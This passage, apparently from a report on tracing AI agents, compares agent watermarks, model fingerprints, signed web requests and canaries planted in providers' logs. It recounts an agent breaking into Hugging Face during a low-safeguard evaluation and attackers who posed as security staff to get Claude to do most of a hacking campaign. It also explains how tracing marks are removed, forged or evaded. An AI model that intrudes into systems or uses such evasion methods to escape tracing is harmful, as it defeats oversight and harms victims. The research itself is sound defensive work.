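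An and colleagues tested SeqWM with three small open-weight models (Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3 4B). On ToolBench and ALFWorld, the marked logs scored 5.5 to 11.4 standard deviations above the random keys. On OASIS, a simulated social network with few kinds of action, they scored 2.5 to 5.2 above. Detection stayed close to perfect when a small share of the actions was missing and declined gradually as more went missing.

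These scores depend on many actions. For ToolBench, An and colleagues' formula predicts a gap of 193 points between marked and unmarked logs, which by the same formula requires at least 386 scored actions. A ToolBench run had at most six steps, so the test must have pooled dozens of runs. An and colleagues scored AgentMark with a yes-or-no test that doesn't read its identifier, and in that comparison it looked undetectable. When Ji and colleagues ran AgentMark's own decoder on sets of 20 ToolBench runs, the decoder recovered a 16-bit identifier from 29 of 30 sets.

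SeqWM also changes what the agent does, perhaps considerably. An and colleagues say it preserves the agent's usefulness, but they give no task success rates. They give every available action a weight of at least 0.2 before applying the bias. With that minimum, an agent that is 97% sure of one action, with 2% and 1% for two others, would take one of the unlikely actions 29% of the time. In a household game, this may only waste a few moves, but an agent handling payments could do real damage.

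### When a reseller can edit the log

Steps may be deleted from a log by accident, but some companies have reasons to alter one. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a reseller that offers a developer's agent as its own product. The reseller stores the logs for billing and can edit them before anyone else sees them. It can delete records, which defeats any watermark that depends on position, or rename tools and reword observations, which defeats any watermark that depends on content.

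TRACE therefore puts two marks in the same log. The selection mark uses Aaronson's method for choosing tokens to choose actions, with a key that depends on the previous action. It leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged, and deleting an action from the log disrupts the mark only at the next decision. The tally mark is in the number of records. The software adds a redundant record after about half of the agent's decisions, selected by a key that depends only on the task and the position. Rewording the records does not change how many follow each decision.

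Gao and colleagues compared the design with AgentMark and a biased watermark on GPT-5.4-mini. The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed.

| Tasks | No watermark | AgentMark | Biased watermark | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar settings | 82.4% | 84.0% | 74.3% | 83.6% |
| ALFWorld, new settings | 81.3% | 83.8% | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| ToolBench | 77.2% | 78.9% | 77.6% | 76.6% |

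The unmarked agent, AgentMark and TRACE differ from one another about as much as repeated runs do. The biased watermark does clear harm only on ALFWorld, as in Huang and colleagues' tests.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the selection mark was detectable in 87% to 94% of single ALFWorld logs and the tally mark in about 85%. ToolBench logs contained only 1.4 usable decisions on average, and no watermark in the comparison could be reliably detected from one log alone. Pooling ten logs made the tally mark detectable every time. Gao and colleagues prove that the selection mark's expected signal from a decision is at least half the decision's entropy, in suitable units, and zero when the agent has no real choice.

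On pooled ToolBench logs, deleting 70% of the observations lowered the selection mark's score from 11.3 to 4.1 standard deviations, which is still detectable. The tally mark became undetectable at around 50% deletion. Gao and colleagues then had a language model replace recorded actions with other plausible ones. The tally mark's score stayed at 14.3 however many actions were replaced, but the selection mark, AgentMark and the biased watermark all disappeared. When the attacks were combined, both TRACE marks became undetectable only near the extreme, for example with 70% of the observations deleted and at least 60% of the actions replaced.

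These tests delete observations at random, but a reseller who knows the design could choose which records to delete. The added records only repeat what the log already contains, so the reseller could remove them all without losing anything a customer would miss, and then rename the actions. Gao and colleagues answer that an auditor could spot the missing records by comparing the log with what the agent actually executed. But a developer that has kept its own record of the execution can probably settle the dispute without a watermark.

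TRACE also can't identify the new model if the reseller quietly switches to a cheaper one. The missing mark shows only that something is wrong.

### Renamed tools and forged logs

Ji and colleagues deal with renaming by marking an action's meaning instead of its name. They use a public language encoder to sort 2,128 ToolBench tools into 100 groups of similar meaning, so a tool for finding flights should stay in its group if it is renamed. Much as in SeqWM, the key and the previous action's group determine which groups the agent should favour next.

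They tested five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, pooling 20 ToolBench runs or three ALFWorld runs for each test. The table gives the share of marked samples detected at a 1% false positive rate, as a range across the five models. "Exact names" is a version of SeqWM.

| Condition | ToolBench, exact names | ToolBench, meaning | ALFWorld, exact names | ALFWorld, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
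| Unaltered log | 100% | 71–84% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Reworded actions | 5–17% | 49–66% | 0–1% | 92–97% |
| 30% of steps deleted | 81–93% | 45–59% | 90–94% | 65–79% |
| Both | 3–8% | 21–34% | 0–1% | 48–56% |

Grouping tools cuts the capacity by about half, because choices between tools in the same group no longer carry information. Ji and colleagues estimate that a 128-bit identifier would need at least 422 steps. They measure the watermark's effect by how often the agent makes the same choice it would have made without it, which was 72% to 83% of the time on ToolBench and 56% to 70% on ALFWorld. This doesn't measure how many tasks the agent still completed.

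A simpler remedy may work as well. Ji and colleagues added the encoder to AgentMark's decoder so that it could match renamed tools to the originals before decoding. The decoder then recovered a 16-bit identifier from 90% of the reworded ToolBench samples, whereas their own mark was detected in 53% of the same samples. An auditor who has the developer's list of tools could use this approach without changing the watermark.

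Forging is harder to deal with. An innocent developer could take the blame for a log that its agent never produced. If the groups of actions are public, an attacker can work out from a single marked log which ones the key favours. In Ji and colleagues' tests, every such forgery succeeded. When they made the grouping depend on the secret key, 21% of forgeries still passed with a coarse grouping and about 1% with a very fine one. But in a very fine grouping, a slightly reworded action can easily land in a different group. Ji and colleagues used different settings to measure resistance to rewording and to forging, so it isn't clear that one setting can provide both.

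A secret grouping doesn't help against an attacker who copies marked steps. Forgeries made by stringing together transitions from genuine logs passed 76% to 98% of the time, about as often as the owner's real logs.

In *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to keys that recur. If the same three actions always lead to the same preferences, anyone who reads enough logs can learn those preferences. Their design, AgentAnchor, gives every run a new public session number and mixes it into the key, so preferences learned from old sessions are useless in a new one.

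They tested this by letting an attacker study 200 marked logs and rewrite 50 unmarked ones. When the keys depended only on recent actions, as in SeqWM, 9 of the 50 forgeries passed. When the keys depended on the step number and recent actions, roughly as in AgentMark, 17 passed. When they depended on the meaning of recent observations, 41 passed, but only one did after a fresh session number was added to the key. The comparison tests only the keys, not the other designs in full. Rahaman and colleagues also prove that if a forger has seen only other sessions, the forgeries pass no more often than the detector's false positive rate, apart from a negligible term. The proof covers copied steps too, as long as the forged log has a new session number. It doesn't hold if session numbers repeat, and when the attacker had already seen the target sessions, 44 of 50 forgeries passed. The numbers should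 therefore be issued by someone other than the log's holder, such as the marketplace where the agent is shopping.

Rahaman and colleagues tested detection with the model Gemma 2 9B. Their detector identifies an owner only if a log scores above nearly all of 1,999 random keys and points to a single identifier. It correctly identified the owner of 42 out of 50 single ALFWorld logs and 13 out of 30 single logs from WebShop, a simulated online shop. It succeeded with every set of five logs on both benchmarks, and it never identified a wrong owner or flagged an unmarked log in these tests. With 30% of the steps missing, it could not identify the owner of any single ALFWorld log, but it still succeeded with eight out of ten sets of five.

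AgentAnchor is easy to remove. Renaming the actions or stripping out the session number erased it completely, even from pooled logs. The watermark also changes the agent's behaviour more than AgentMark or TRACE does. At a typical marked step, about 38% of the probability moved to other actions, and Rahaman and colleagues don't claim that the agent completes as many tasks as it would without the watermark.

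### Marks that protect property and marks in joint texts

Some behavioural watermarks are instead meant to prove that someone copied an agent or its training data. Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe one called ActHook in *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*. The owner of a collection of agent logs adds a secret phrase to some prompts and a harmless extra action, such as checking that a file exists after creating it, to the matching logs. A model trained on these logs learns to perform the extra action when it sees the phrase. The owner can later query a suspect model with and without the phrase and compare how often it performs the action. By Meng and colleagues' formula, if the phrase raises that rate from 5% to 30%, about 26 queries are enough for a 1% false positive rate and a 5% chance of missing a copy.

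ActHook was tested on agents for mathematics, web search and software engineering. With Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, about 94% of the time a model trained on marked logs scored higher on watermark detection than one that wasn't, with almost no loss of task performance. The figure stayed above 85% after attempts to remove the marks by filtering, paraphrasing or summarising the logs.

The owner has a suspect model and can query it as often as necessary, while a victim has only one past event and may not know which model to query. ActHook also leaves no mark on ordinary runs, because they don't contain the secret phrase.

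Rahaman and colleagues describe two other designs. TrajMark encodes the owner's identity in a coding agent's file-reading actions and adds seals that show where someone has edited the log. MemMark marks what an agent writes to its long-term memory. AgentWM biases an agent toward certain tool sequences over others that achieve the same result, so that a model trained to imitate the agent picks up the same bias. This helps catch imitators but complicates tracing, because a marked action could come from either the original or the copy.

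Tracing is more complicated when several agents write one text. A planner, a researcher and an editor may each contribute to a report, but the reader receives only the final version. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case, and Ji and colleagues cite it as a method for attributing work within a team of agents. The simplest approach is to give each agent its own text watermark key and test every passage with all the keys. Each passage would have to be nearly as long as the 200-token email in the green-list example to give a clear result, so a tracer could tell which agent wrote a long paragraph but not which one changed a clause. An editor that rewrites everything would also replace the other agents' marks with its own. If the agents belong to different model families, the developers' ordinary watermarks could separate their passages without special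 keys, as long as each developer tests the text.

### What the verifier needs and what a victim has

All the action-marking tests above require the agent's own log and a verifier who holds the secret key, but they differ in what else they require.

| Design | Actions in order | Options available at each step | Their probabilities | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentMark | yes | yes | yes | What the agent saw, and its recent history |
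| SeqWM | yes | yes | no | None |
| TRACE | yes | yes | no | Number of records after each decision, task identifier |
| AgentAnchor | yes | yes | yes | What the agent saw, session number |
| Ji and colleagues' semantic mark | yes | no | no | The encoder and the groups of actions |

An outside victim almost never has the probabilities. They exist only if the operator's software obtains and saves them, and the operator has no ordinary reason to send them to a stranger. AgentMark and AgentAnchor are therefore useful mainly to someone who can get the operator's log, such as a business partner or an investigator. Huang and colleagues also tested decoding when the original observations were missing and only a reworded version survived. The decoder recovered the right bits at 17% of the marked steps. Ji and colleagues note that the test kept the original keys, so the 17% doesn't reflect the further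 loss of accuracy from computing keys on reworded text.

A website owner is better placed than most victims because the site's server records an agent's requests in order, and the owner knows which links and buttons each page offered. That might be enough for SeqWM or the semantic mark if the owner sent the records to whoever holds the key. But if the agent looked something up elsewhere between two clicks, the site's record has a gap that the owner can't see. Someone would also have to translate web addresses into the names that the agent's software uses for its actions. None of these tests used a website's records.

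A behavioural watermark would have been useless for tracing the Philadelphia tip, because a single submitted form can't carry anywhere near 26 bits.

A server that an agent has broken into may have a record of hundreds of commands, so length is less of a problem. But all five designs need the agent to choose from a list, and an agent at a command line can type anything. Rahaman and colleagues had the same problem with search terms in WebShop and left them unmarked. To mark a break-in, a developer would have to sort commands into fixed types, such as listing files or trying a password, and make the model use a key to choose among them. Anyone testing the victim's log would first have to sort its commands in the same way.

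## Identifying a model or its operator without a watermark

Investigators may not be able to identify the model behind an attack, even from a long log. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous agent had broken into its internal systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model had produced them. The following week OpenAI said the agent had run on its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, during an evaluation with reduced safeguards.

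OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in that evaluation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the origin of the attack became clear only when the two companies' investigations connected. Without a watermark, Hugging Face could have tried to recognise the model by its typical behaviour, looked for a signed identifier in the agent's requests, or asked AI companies to search their logs.

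### Recognising a model by its choice of tools

A model that can send an email with a Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo tool will tend to favour one of them for no practical reason. Models pick up such preferences in training, and the preferences differ between models. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check whether a company that sells access to a model is running that model. In a survey the paper cites, about 46% of 24 tested services failed an identity check, and the survey found cases of services replacing GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. An operator can therefore be wrong about which model its own agent uses.

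The auditor prepares 20 situations, each with several tools that would do the job equally well, and puts each situation to the suspect service 50 times with the tools in random order. The auditor then puts the same situations to a trusted version of the advertised model, which can be a downloaded copy if the model is open-weight or the developer's official service if it is closed.

For each situation *k* and possible choice *a*, let *r<sub>k,a</sub>* be the share of times that the trusted copy made that choice and *s<sub>k,a</sub>* the share for the suspect. With *K* situations, the distance between the two is

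*T* = (1/*K*²) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> Σ<sub>*a*</sub> (*r<sub>k,a</sub>* − *s<sub>k,a</sub>*)²

Suppose the trusted copy picks Gmail 35 times, Outlook 10 times and Yahoo 5 times, while the suspect picks them 20, 20 and 10 times. The shares differ by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.14, so this situation contributes 0.14/400 to *T*.

Some difference will arise by chance even if both services run the same model. To find out how much, the auditor pools the 100 answers to each situation, splits them at random into two groups of 50 and recalculates *T*. The auditor repeats this 1,000 times and rejects the provider's claim if the real *T* is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones.

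Wang and colleagues tested 36 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. The method distinguished all 630 pairs and never classified a model as different from itself. It also distinguished nine closed OpenAI models from one another, and it accepted all nine as genuine when the researchers bought access to them through a reseller.

Models from the same family tend to have similar habits. In seven of the eight families with more than one member, models were on average 1.8 to 3 times farther from models in other families than from each other. The exception was Hermes, whose makers built it by further training Llama and Mistral models. Each Hermes model stayed closer to the model it came from than to the other Hermes models, so a tracer who relied on this fingerprint might contact the wrong company. Further training can also change a model's habits greatly. One Qwen3 model with extra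 training in step-by-step reasoning was about 14 times farther from the other Qwen3 models than they were from each other.

### How text tests accuse honest providers

Earlier audits compared the wording of a model's answers. Model Equality Testing (MET) compares them character by character, and a test called RUT uses how highly the trusted model ranks each token the suspect wrote. Both can give a wrong result when a provider adds its own instructions, called a system prompt, before the customer's text. The added words slightly change the probabilities of the tokens that follow, and one different token changes the rest of the answer. The auditor can't see the added instructions and may conclude that the provider has swapped the model.

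Wang and colleagues measured how often identification methods make false accusations, using five open-weight models. They left each model unchanged and added only a system prompt, so every rejection was a false accusation. The methods they tested included a version of LLMmap, a tool that compares the meaning of answers.

| Test | Blank space added | "You are a helpful assistant." | Customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | False accusations |
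|---|---|---|---|---|
| MET | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 67% |
| RUT | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 53% |
| LLMmap, adapted | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 20% |
| AgentProv | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 7% |

AgentProv did better because a sentence about being helpful rarely changes which email tool a model tends to use. But its 7% error rate comes from one error in 15 tests, so the true rate could be as high as about 30%. The error occurred when a small Gemma model formatted its tool calls differently under the longest prompt.

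Such additions are common. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 services on the marketplace OpenRouter and found that 44% departed from the model's official input format, in some cases because of a hidden system prompt. They also audited nine OpenRouter services that offered open-weight models. AgentProv accepted seven, RUT two and MET one. Nobody outside those providers knows what they were running, so this comparison can't show which test was right.

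A dishonest provider can try to fool AgentProv. Instructing a cheaper model to imitate the advertised one didn't work, even with examples of the tool choices to copy. Wang and colleagues also trained a cheaper model on the real model's choices, but it passed only in the situations it had been trained on and failed in new ones. Sending some requests to the real model worked better. In two tests, the cheaper model escaped detection once the real one was answering 40% or 50% of the requests.

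An AgentProv audit costs less than a dollar, but it requires 1,000 live queries to the suspect service. The queries cover 20 situations in which the agent can choose between equivalent tools, with 50 repetitions of each. Hugging Face had only a log of what an agent had done over a weekend, and no service to query. The log is unlikely to have contained 20 such situations, let alone the repetitions. AgentProv becomes useful later in an investigation, when a tracer has found the operator or reseller and wants to check its claim about which model it used.

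### Recognising a past visitor from its clicks

A website can record an agent's behaviour during a visit and examine the record afterwards. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) added a small script to web pages to log every click, scroll and keypress with its time. They had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, then trained a classifier to identify the model from the log.

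Lugoloobi and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's visits that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model. The best score was 96%, for Seed 2.0 Lite on one set of Wikipedia tasks, and the worst was 45%, for a GLM model on shopping tasks. Random guessing would score about 7%. The most useful clues were in the timing, such as how much the pauses between actions varied. Random delays made the classifier less accurate until the researchers retrained it on delayed visits, after which it relied more on where and how the agents clicked.

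All the agents in the main experiment used the same harness, the software that shows a model the page and carries out its actions. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another. Training on a mixture of two harnesses brought the average F1 score back to between 0.74 and 0.81, but an investigator can't collect training data for an attacker's private harness. The method also has trouble recognising when a model wasn't in its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored above 0.6 for most of the models that Lugoloobi and colleagues left out, but as low as 0.38 for Seed 2.0 Lite.

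Other traces point to the harness, the software around the model, more than to the model itself. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined clicks and mouse movements with technical details of the connection, such as how the browser sets up encryption and describes itself to the site. In a small test on their own website, their classifier identified six agent products without error and distinguished them from people and conventional web crawlers. Three of the six, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the classifier must have told them apart by their harnesses.

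Identifying the product can still help a victim if a single company runs it, because the company will have logs. AutoGen and Browser Use are open-source programs that anyone can run, so identifying them doesn't reveal who the operator was. These methods also work only if the site was already recording the right details. A script in a web page records nothing about an agent that sends commands straight to a server, as intruders often do, and a visit to submit a single form provides very few clicks to analyse.

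Developers may not want such fingerprints to work. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe their fingerprint as a security risk, because a malicious site that identifies a visiting model can choose an attack known to work against that model.

### Identifiers for agents

An agent could instead present an identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving one to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the agent could use the identifier to look up information about it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that a unique identifier could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer, and calls the attached information an agent card. An identifier for each instance would be much more precise than a watermark shared by a whole model family.

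*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal agents' identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. An agent might also divide a harmful task among sub-agents it creates, so anyone tracing the task would need to know which identifiers belong together. The EU's rule that agents must disclose to people that they are AI could encourage operators to adopt identifiers, but the disclosure doesn't have to name the operator.

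### Signing and checking a web request

The most developed identification scheme for agents on the web is Web Bot Auth, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the procedure:

1. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a web address.
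2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign at least the name of the site it is contacting and the address of the public key. It adds the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the key's address.
4. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks that the signature is genuine and has not expired.
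5. If both checks succeed, the site can record the address as the agent's identifier and set rules for it.

A valid signature shows that the signer held a key published at that address. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show who operates the agent or whether the agent is harmless. It also doesn't identify the model, but a companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), defines a format for operators to publish information about their agents.

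A minimal signature does not cover the body of a request, which usually contains the text of a submitted form. If Anthropic's test system had signed the Philadelphia tip this way, the police could have shown that the system had contacted their site, but not that it had sent those words. Until the signature expires, anyone who has a copy can attach it to a different message to the same site. To prevent this, the operator can include a digest, a short code computed from the body, and sign that too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests have no body, and computing a digest would slow down the ones that do. An operator whose agents fill in forms still has good reason to sign a digest.

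Adoption has begun, mostly among services that check signatures. According to *web-bot-auth*, an explanatory article on the protocol, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, checks them in its firewall and bot-management services. It recommends that signatures expire after about a minute, whereas the draft standard allows up to a day. The working group was due to submit its specification for approval by the end of April 2026, but the September version was still a draft. Meunier and Major, who work for Cloudflare and Google, note that most web requests carry no signature.

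### If sites refuse unsigned agents

An operator who wants to stay anonymous can leave the signature off. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents, and they warn that a missing signature is not evidence of anything. People's browsers don't normally sign requests either, so a site that rejected every unsigned request would lose its human visitors.

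Some services could easily require signatures. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that a service that expects to deal only with agents can require identifiers, while one that also deals with people will find this harder. It would be especially hard for a police website that invites tips from the public, because the site exists to hear from strangers. The site would first have to work out which visitors were agents, perhaps with a puzzle that is hard for machines or the kind of fingerprinting Kang and colleagues describe, and then ask only those visitors to sign. Honest operators would have a strong reason to comply, but the rule would also give dishonest ones a strong reason to make their agents look human. Few sites even try to identify agents. Kang and colleagues cite a finding that only 2% of the 10,000 most popular websites actively block AI crawlers.

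A malicious operator could also publish a key at a new web address, sign every request correctly and abandon the address after the attack. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this. A site that wanted protection would have to accept only addresses it had some reason to trust, and most sites would probably leave that decision to a company such as Cloudflare. Operators on the approved list would be easy to trace and would have something to lose. But a few companies would then have great influence over which agents could use the web, and a student with a home-made research agent might find it hard to get approval.

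A signature requirement would help against break-ins mainly by blocking unsigned material rather than tracing attackers, because someone who plants a malicious dataset, as in the Hugging Face attack, will not sign it with a traceable key.

### Planting a clue in the provider's logs

A family-wide watermark or a fingerprint can't identify the customer behind an agent. To find the customer, Chocron and colleagues put a clue into the agent's input. They assume that the agent uses a hosted model and that the provider's logs record when each input arrived.

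Suppose a victim reports to the police that a scam agent is messaging them. The police reply to the agent and include an invented reference number, such as RMA-7T4Q19. The agent passes the reply to its model, and the number enters the model provider's log. The police then send the number and a narrow time window to every participating provider, and each searches the inputs its models received during that window. A provider that finds the number can identify the session and the account. It can warn or suspend the customer, or give the police the customer's name through legal channels, and the police never see other customers' data.

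Chocron and colleagues call the planted item a canary. When the operator did not try to hide, an exact search found every reference number planted in a conversation and every random code planted in a hacking exercise. Ordinary software can remove a code before it reaches the model, so where the code is placed matters. When a filter stripped tracking data from web pages, codes in filenames still reached the model 90% of the time, compared with 28% for codes in hidden form fields.

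A careful criminal can have a second model reword everything before the agent reads it, which destroys exact codes. Chocron and colleagues therefore mark the text's meaning. The authority secretly picks a few properties from a list of about 30, such as the writer's mood or a web page's layout and purpose, and rewrites the text to include them. The provider uses a classifier to look for sessions that contain enough of the chosen properties. The table shows results with five planted properties. "Targeted rewriting" means the operator knows the full list, but not the selection, and tries to replace every listed property they find.

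| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The detection rates for web pages and hacking exercises may be too high, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more data. False matches are a bigger problem. If a provider has 10,000 conversations in progress during the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5% means 150 innocent conversations match. With nine planted properties and at least six needed for a match, the rate fell to 0.2%, or 20 innocent conversations, and the search found 79% of the marked ones. Suspending everyone whose conversation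 matched would be a serious mistake, so Chocron and colleagues have the provider return a ranked list of sessions for people to review.

Evasion makes the agent less useful because the agent needs much of the information the operator would have to remove. In one set of hacking exercises with seven planted properties, the agent solved 31% of the tasks when it read the pages unchanged and 9% after targeted rewriting. An operator could also discard every input that contained suspiciously many listed properties, but to avoid detection in the nine-property test, it would have had to discard 84% of ordinary conversations.

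The authority has to reach the agent while it is still active, or guess where it will go next. It can't do either when all it has is a single past action, but the logs may already contain something just as distinctive. The Philadelphia police had the exact wording of the tip and the minute it arrived. If they had suspected an AI, they could have asked each large provider to search its models' outputs for that wording, and Anthropic would probably have found it if it had included its own tests in the search. Hugging Face could have sent providers the names of a few unusual files that the intruder had listed, since the agent's model would have received those names as input. A site could also prepare for incidents by putting a new random code in the visible text of every page it serves.

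Searching a provider's logs doesn't help if the operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines. If the operator rents the same model from a hosting company, the search works as it would for a closed model, but the host has the logs, not the developer. If the account belongs to a reseller, someone has to repeat the search in the reseller's records. A provider in another country may refuse to search, and compelling it is a separate legal problem.

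### The 2025 espionage campaign

Providers can also detect misuse from their own records and then identify the victims. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's report, describes a handful of successful intrusions among about 30 targets, which included technology companies, banks and government agencies. It doesn't mention a complaint from any victim.

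The targets would have had great difficulty tracing the attack to Claude. The group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, which leave much the same traces whoever operates them. Anthropic had records of the instructions to Claude and the results that came back. They showed thousands of requests at peak times, often several per second, from which Anthropic concluded that Claude was doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

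Even with those records, detection took time. The attackers divided their work into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own and told Claude that they were security staff testing defences. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them, after some of the intrusions had succeeded.

Logs also left two gaps. Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, so it would have missed any part of the campaign that ran on another company's model. The second gap is that knowing which account was used doesn't by itself establish who was using it. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002, but its report doesn't set out the evidence for that, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

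Anthropic now seems to do such tracing routinely. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and hacking groups, lists 37 similar labels for the company's misuse report of September 2026.

### How the methods compare with watermarks

| Method | What it identifies | Whose cooperation it needs | Does it work on open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | The developer or model family | Whoever runs the model must add the mark, and the key holder must test for it or provide a detector | Only if whoever runs the model adds the mark |
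| Behavioural watermark | The model family, or the operator's agent if the operator adds the mark | The same, plus whoever holds the agent's log | Only if whoever runs the agent adds the mark |
| AgentProv | Whether a service is running the model it advertises | Nobody's beyond ordinary access, but the service must still be available to query | Yes, and the auditor can use a downloaded copy for comparison |
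| Click and timing records | The model or agent product, if the classifier has seen that model and harness together | Only the website's, which must have recorded the visit in detail | Yes |
| Signed web requests | The web address where the operator publishes its key, but not necessarily the model | The operator must sign, and the site must check or store the signature | Yes, if the operator signs |
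| Provider's logs | The session and the customer's account | The provider must keep and search its logs; a planted clue also needs an authority that can reach the agent | Only if a provider hosts the model |

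## How marks are lost, removed or forged

Someone has often edited a watermarked text for ordinary reasons before an investigator sees it. Take the 200-token email from the green-list example, which had 130 green tokens where chance would give about 100, and assume that each token's colour depends on the token itself and the four before it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend a window of four, according to Puccetti (2026) in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, but a deployed watermark may use another length.

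Suppose an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random. A position still fits the pattern only if all five tokens survive, which has a chance of 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or about 24%. The excess of 30 green tokens falls to about 7, and *z* falls from 4.2 to 1.0. About one unmarked email in six would score that high. To get back to 4.2 after the same amount of editing, the detector would need about 18 times as much text, or about 3,500 tokens. Replacing only a tenth of the tokens leaves 59% of the positions intact and a *z* of 2.5. OpenAI's tests with synonyms, described earlier, showed a similarly steep fall.

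The location of the changes also matters. If the editor rewrites one block of 50 tokens and leaves the other 150 alone, the edit removes the mark from that block and the four positions after it. About 22 of the 30 extra green tokens remain, and *z* is still 3.1. Paraphrasing can therefore do less damage than a count of changed words suggests. Puccetti cites follow-up work in which Kirchenbauer's group found that paraphrases often keep stretches of the original long enough to carry the mark.

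A translation keeps no stretches of the original wording. If another company's watermarked model does the translating, the result carries that company's mark, and a tracer will identify the model that translated the text instead of the one that wrote it.

Mixing marked text with human writing makes the mark harder to detect, even if the marked text is unchanged. If someone pastes the original 200 tokens into a letter with 800 tokens of human writing, the excess is still 30, but the random variation is larger and *z* is only 1.9. A detector can recover the 4.2 by testing shorter stretches separately, although each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. The score for the whole letter also doesn't show how much of it the model wrote, because a letter written entirely by the model would score about the same if someone later changed a little over a quarter of the words. 樊 reports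 that OpenAI warns that its own mark can't separate the human share of a text from the AI share.

Some watermarks don't depend on neighbouring tokens and tolerate scattered edits much better. Puccetti describes one by Kuditipudi and colleagues that remained detectable in 35-token passages after random edits to up to half the tokens.

### The argument that every watermark can be removed

Someone who wants to remove a mark can simply continue editing. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether any design could withstand that. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without seriously damaging the quality of the text. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edits. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

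1. The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still as good a response to the original request.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a manageable number of such changes can lead from one good response to practically any other.

A watermark with a low false positive rate can cover only a small share of the possible good responses to a request, because otherwise it would flag many that the model never wrote. An attacker can exploit this by making small random changes to a marked response and rejecting any that lower its quality. After enough changes, the text no longer depends on the original response. It doesn't depend on the secret key either, since the key played no part in choosing the changes. The final text is therefore no more likely to test as marked than any other good response, and the chance that it does is about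 equal to the false positive rate.

The attacker doesn't need the key, knowledge of the watermark's design or a model as capable as the marked one. If the false positive rate is *ε*, the attacker succeeds at a rate of about (1 − *ε*)/2 under the simplest version of the theorem. The rate is halved because this version makes the second assumption only for texts of at least median quality. Under a fuller version, the rate is close to 1 − *ε*.

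The final text also doesn't have to mean the same as the original. In Zhang and colleagues' example, another essay that would get the same grade is good enough. Any persuasive message may suit a spammer equally well, but someone passing on particular facts can't change the text as freely.

Zhang and colleagues tried their attack on three watermarks in news passages of about 200 tokens written by the model Llama 2 7B. The watermarks' average scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7 standard deviations. The third watermark was Kuditipudi and colleagues' design, so its tolerance of random edits didn't protect it against an attacker who kept editing. When GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack, it favoured the originals by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the scale counted only strong preferences, so a slight loss of quality in every text would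 not have shown up.

The theorem doesn't show that removal takes little computation. The number of steps depends on how quickly the altered text loses its connection with the original, which Zhang and colleagues don't measure. The second assumption fails when a request has only one good answer, but a watermark can't work there either, because it needs a choice of words. The theorem doesn't apply to people who never try to remove a mark, and Zhang and colleagues expect weak watermarks to remain useful in those cases, for example in keeping AI text out of training data.

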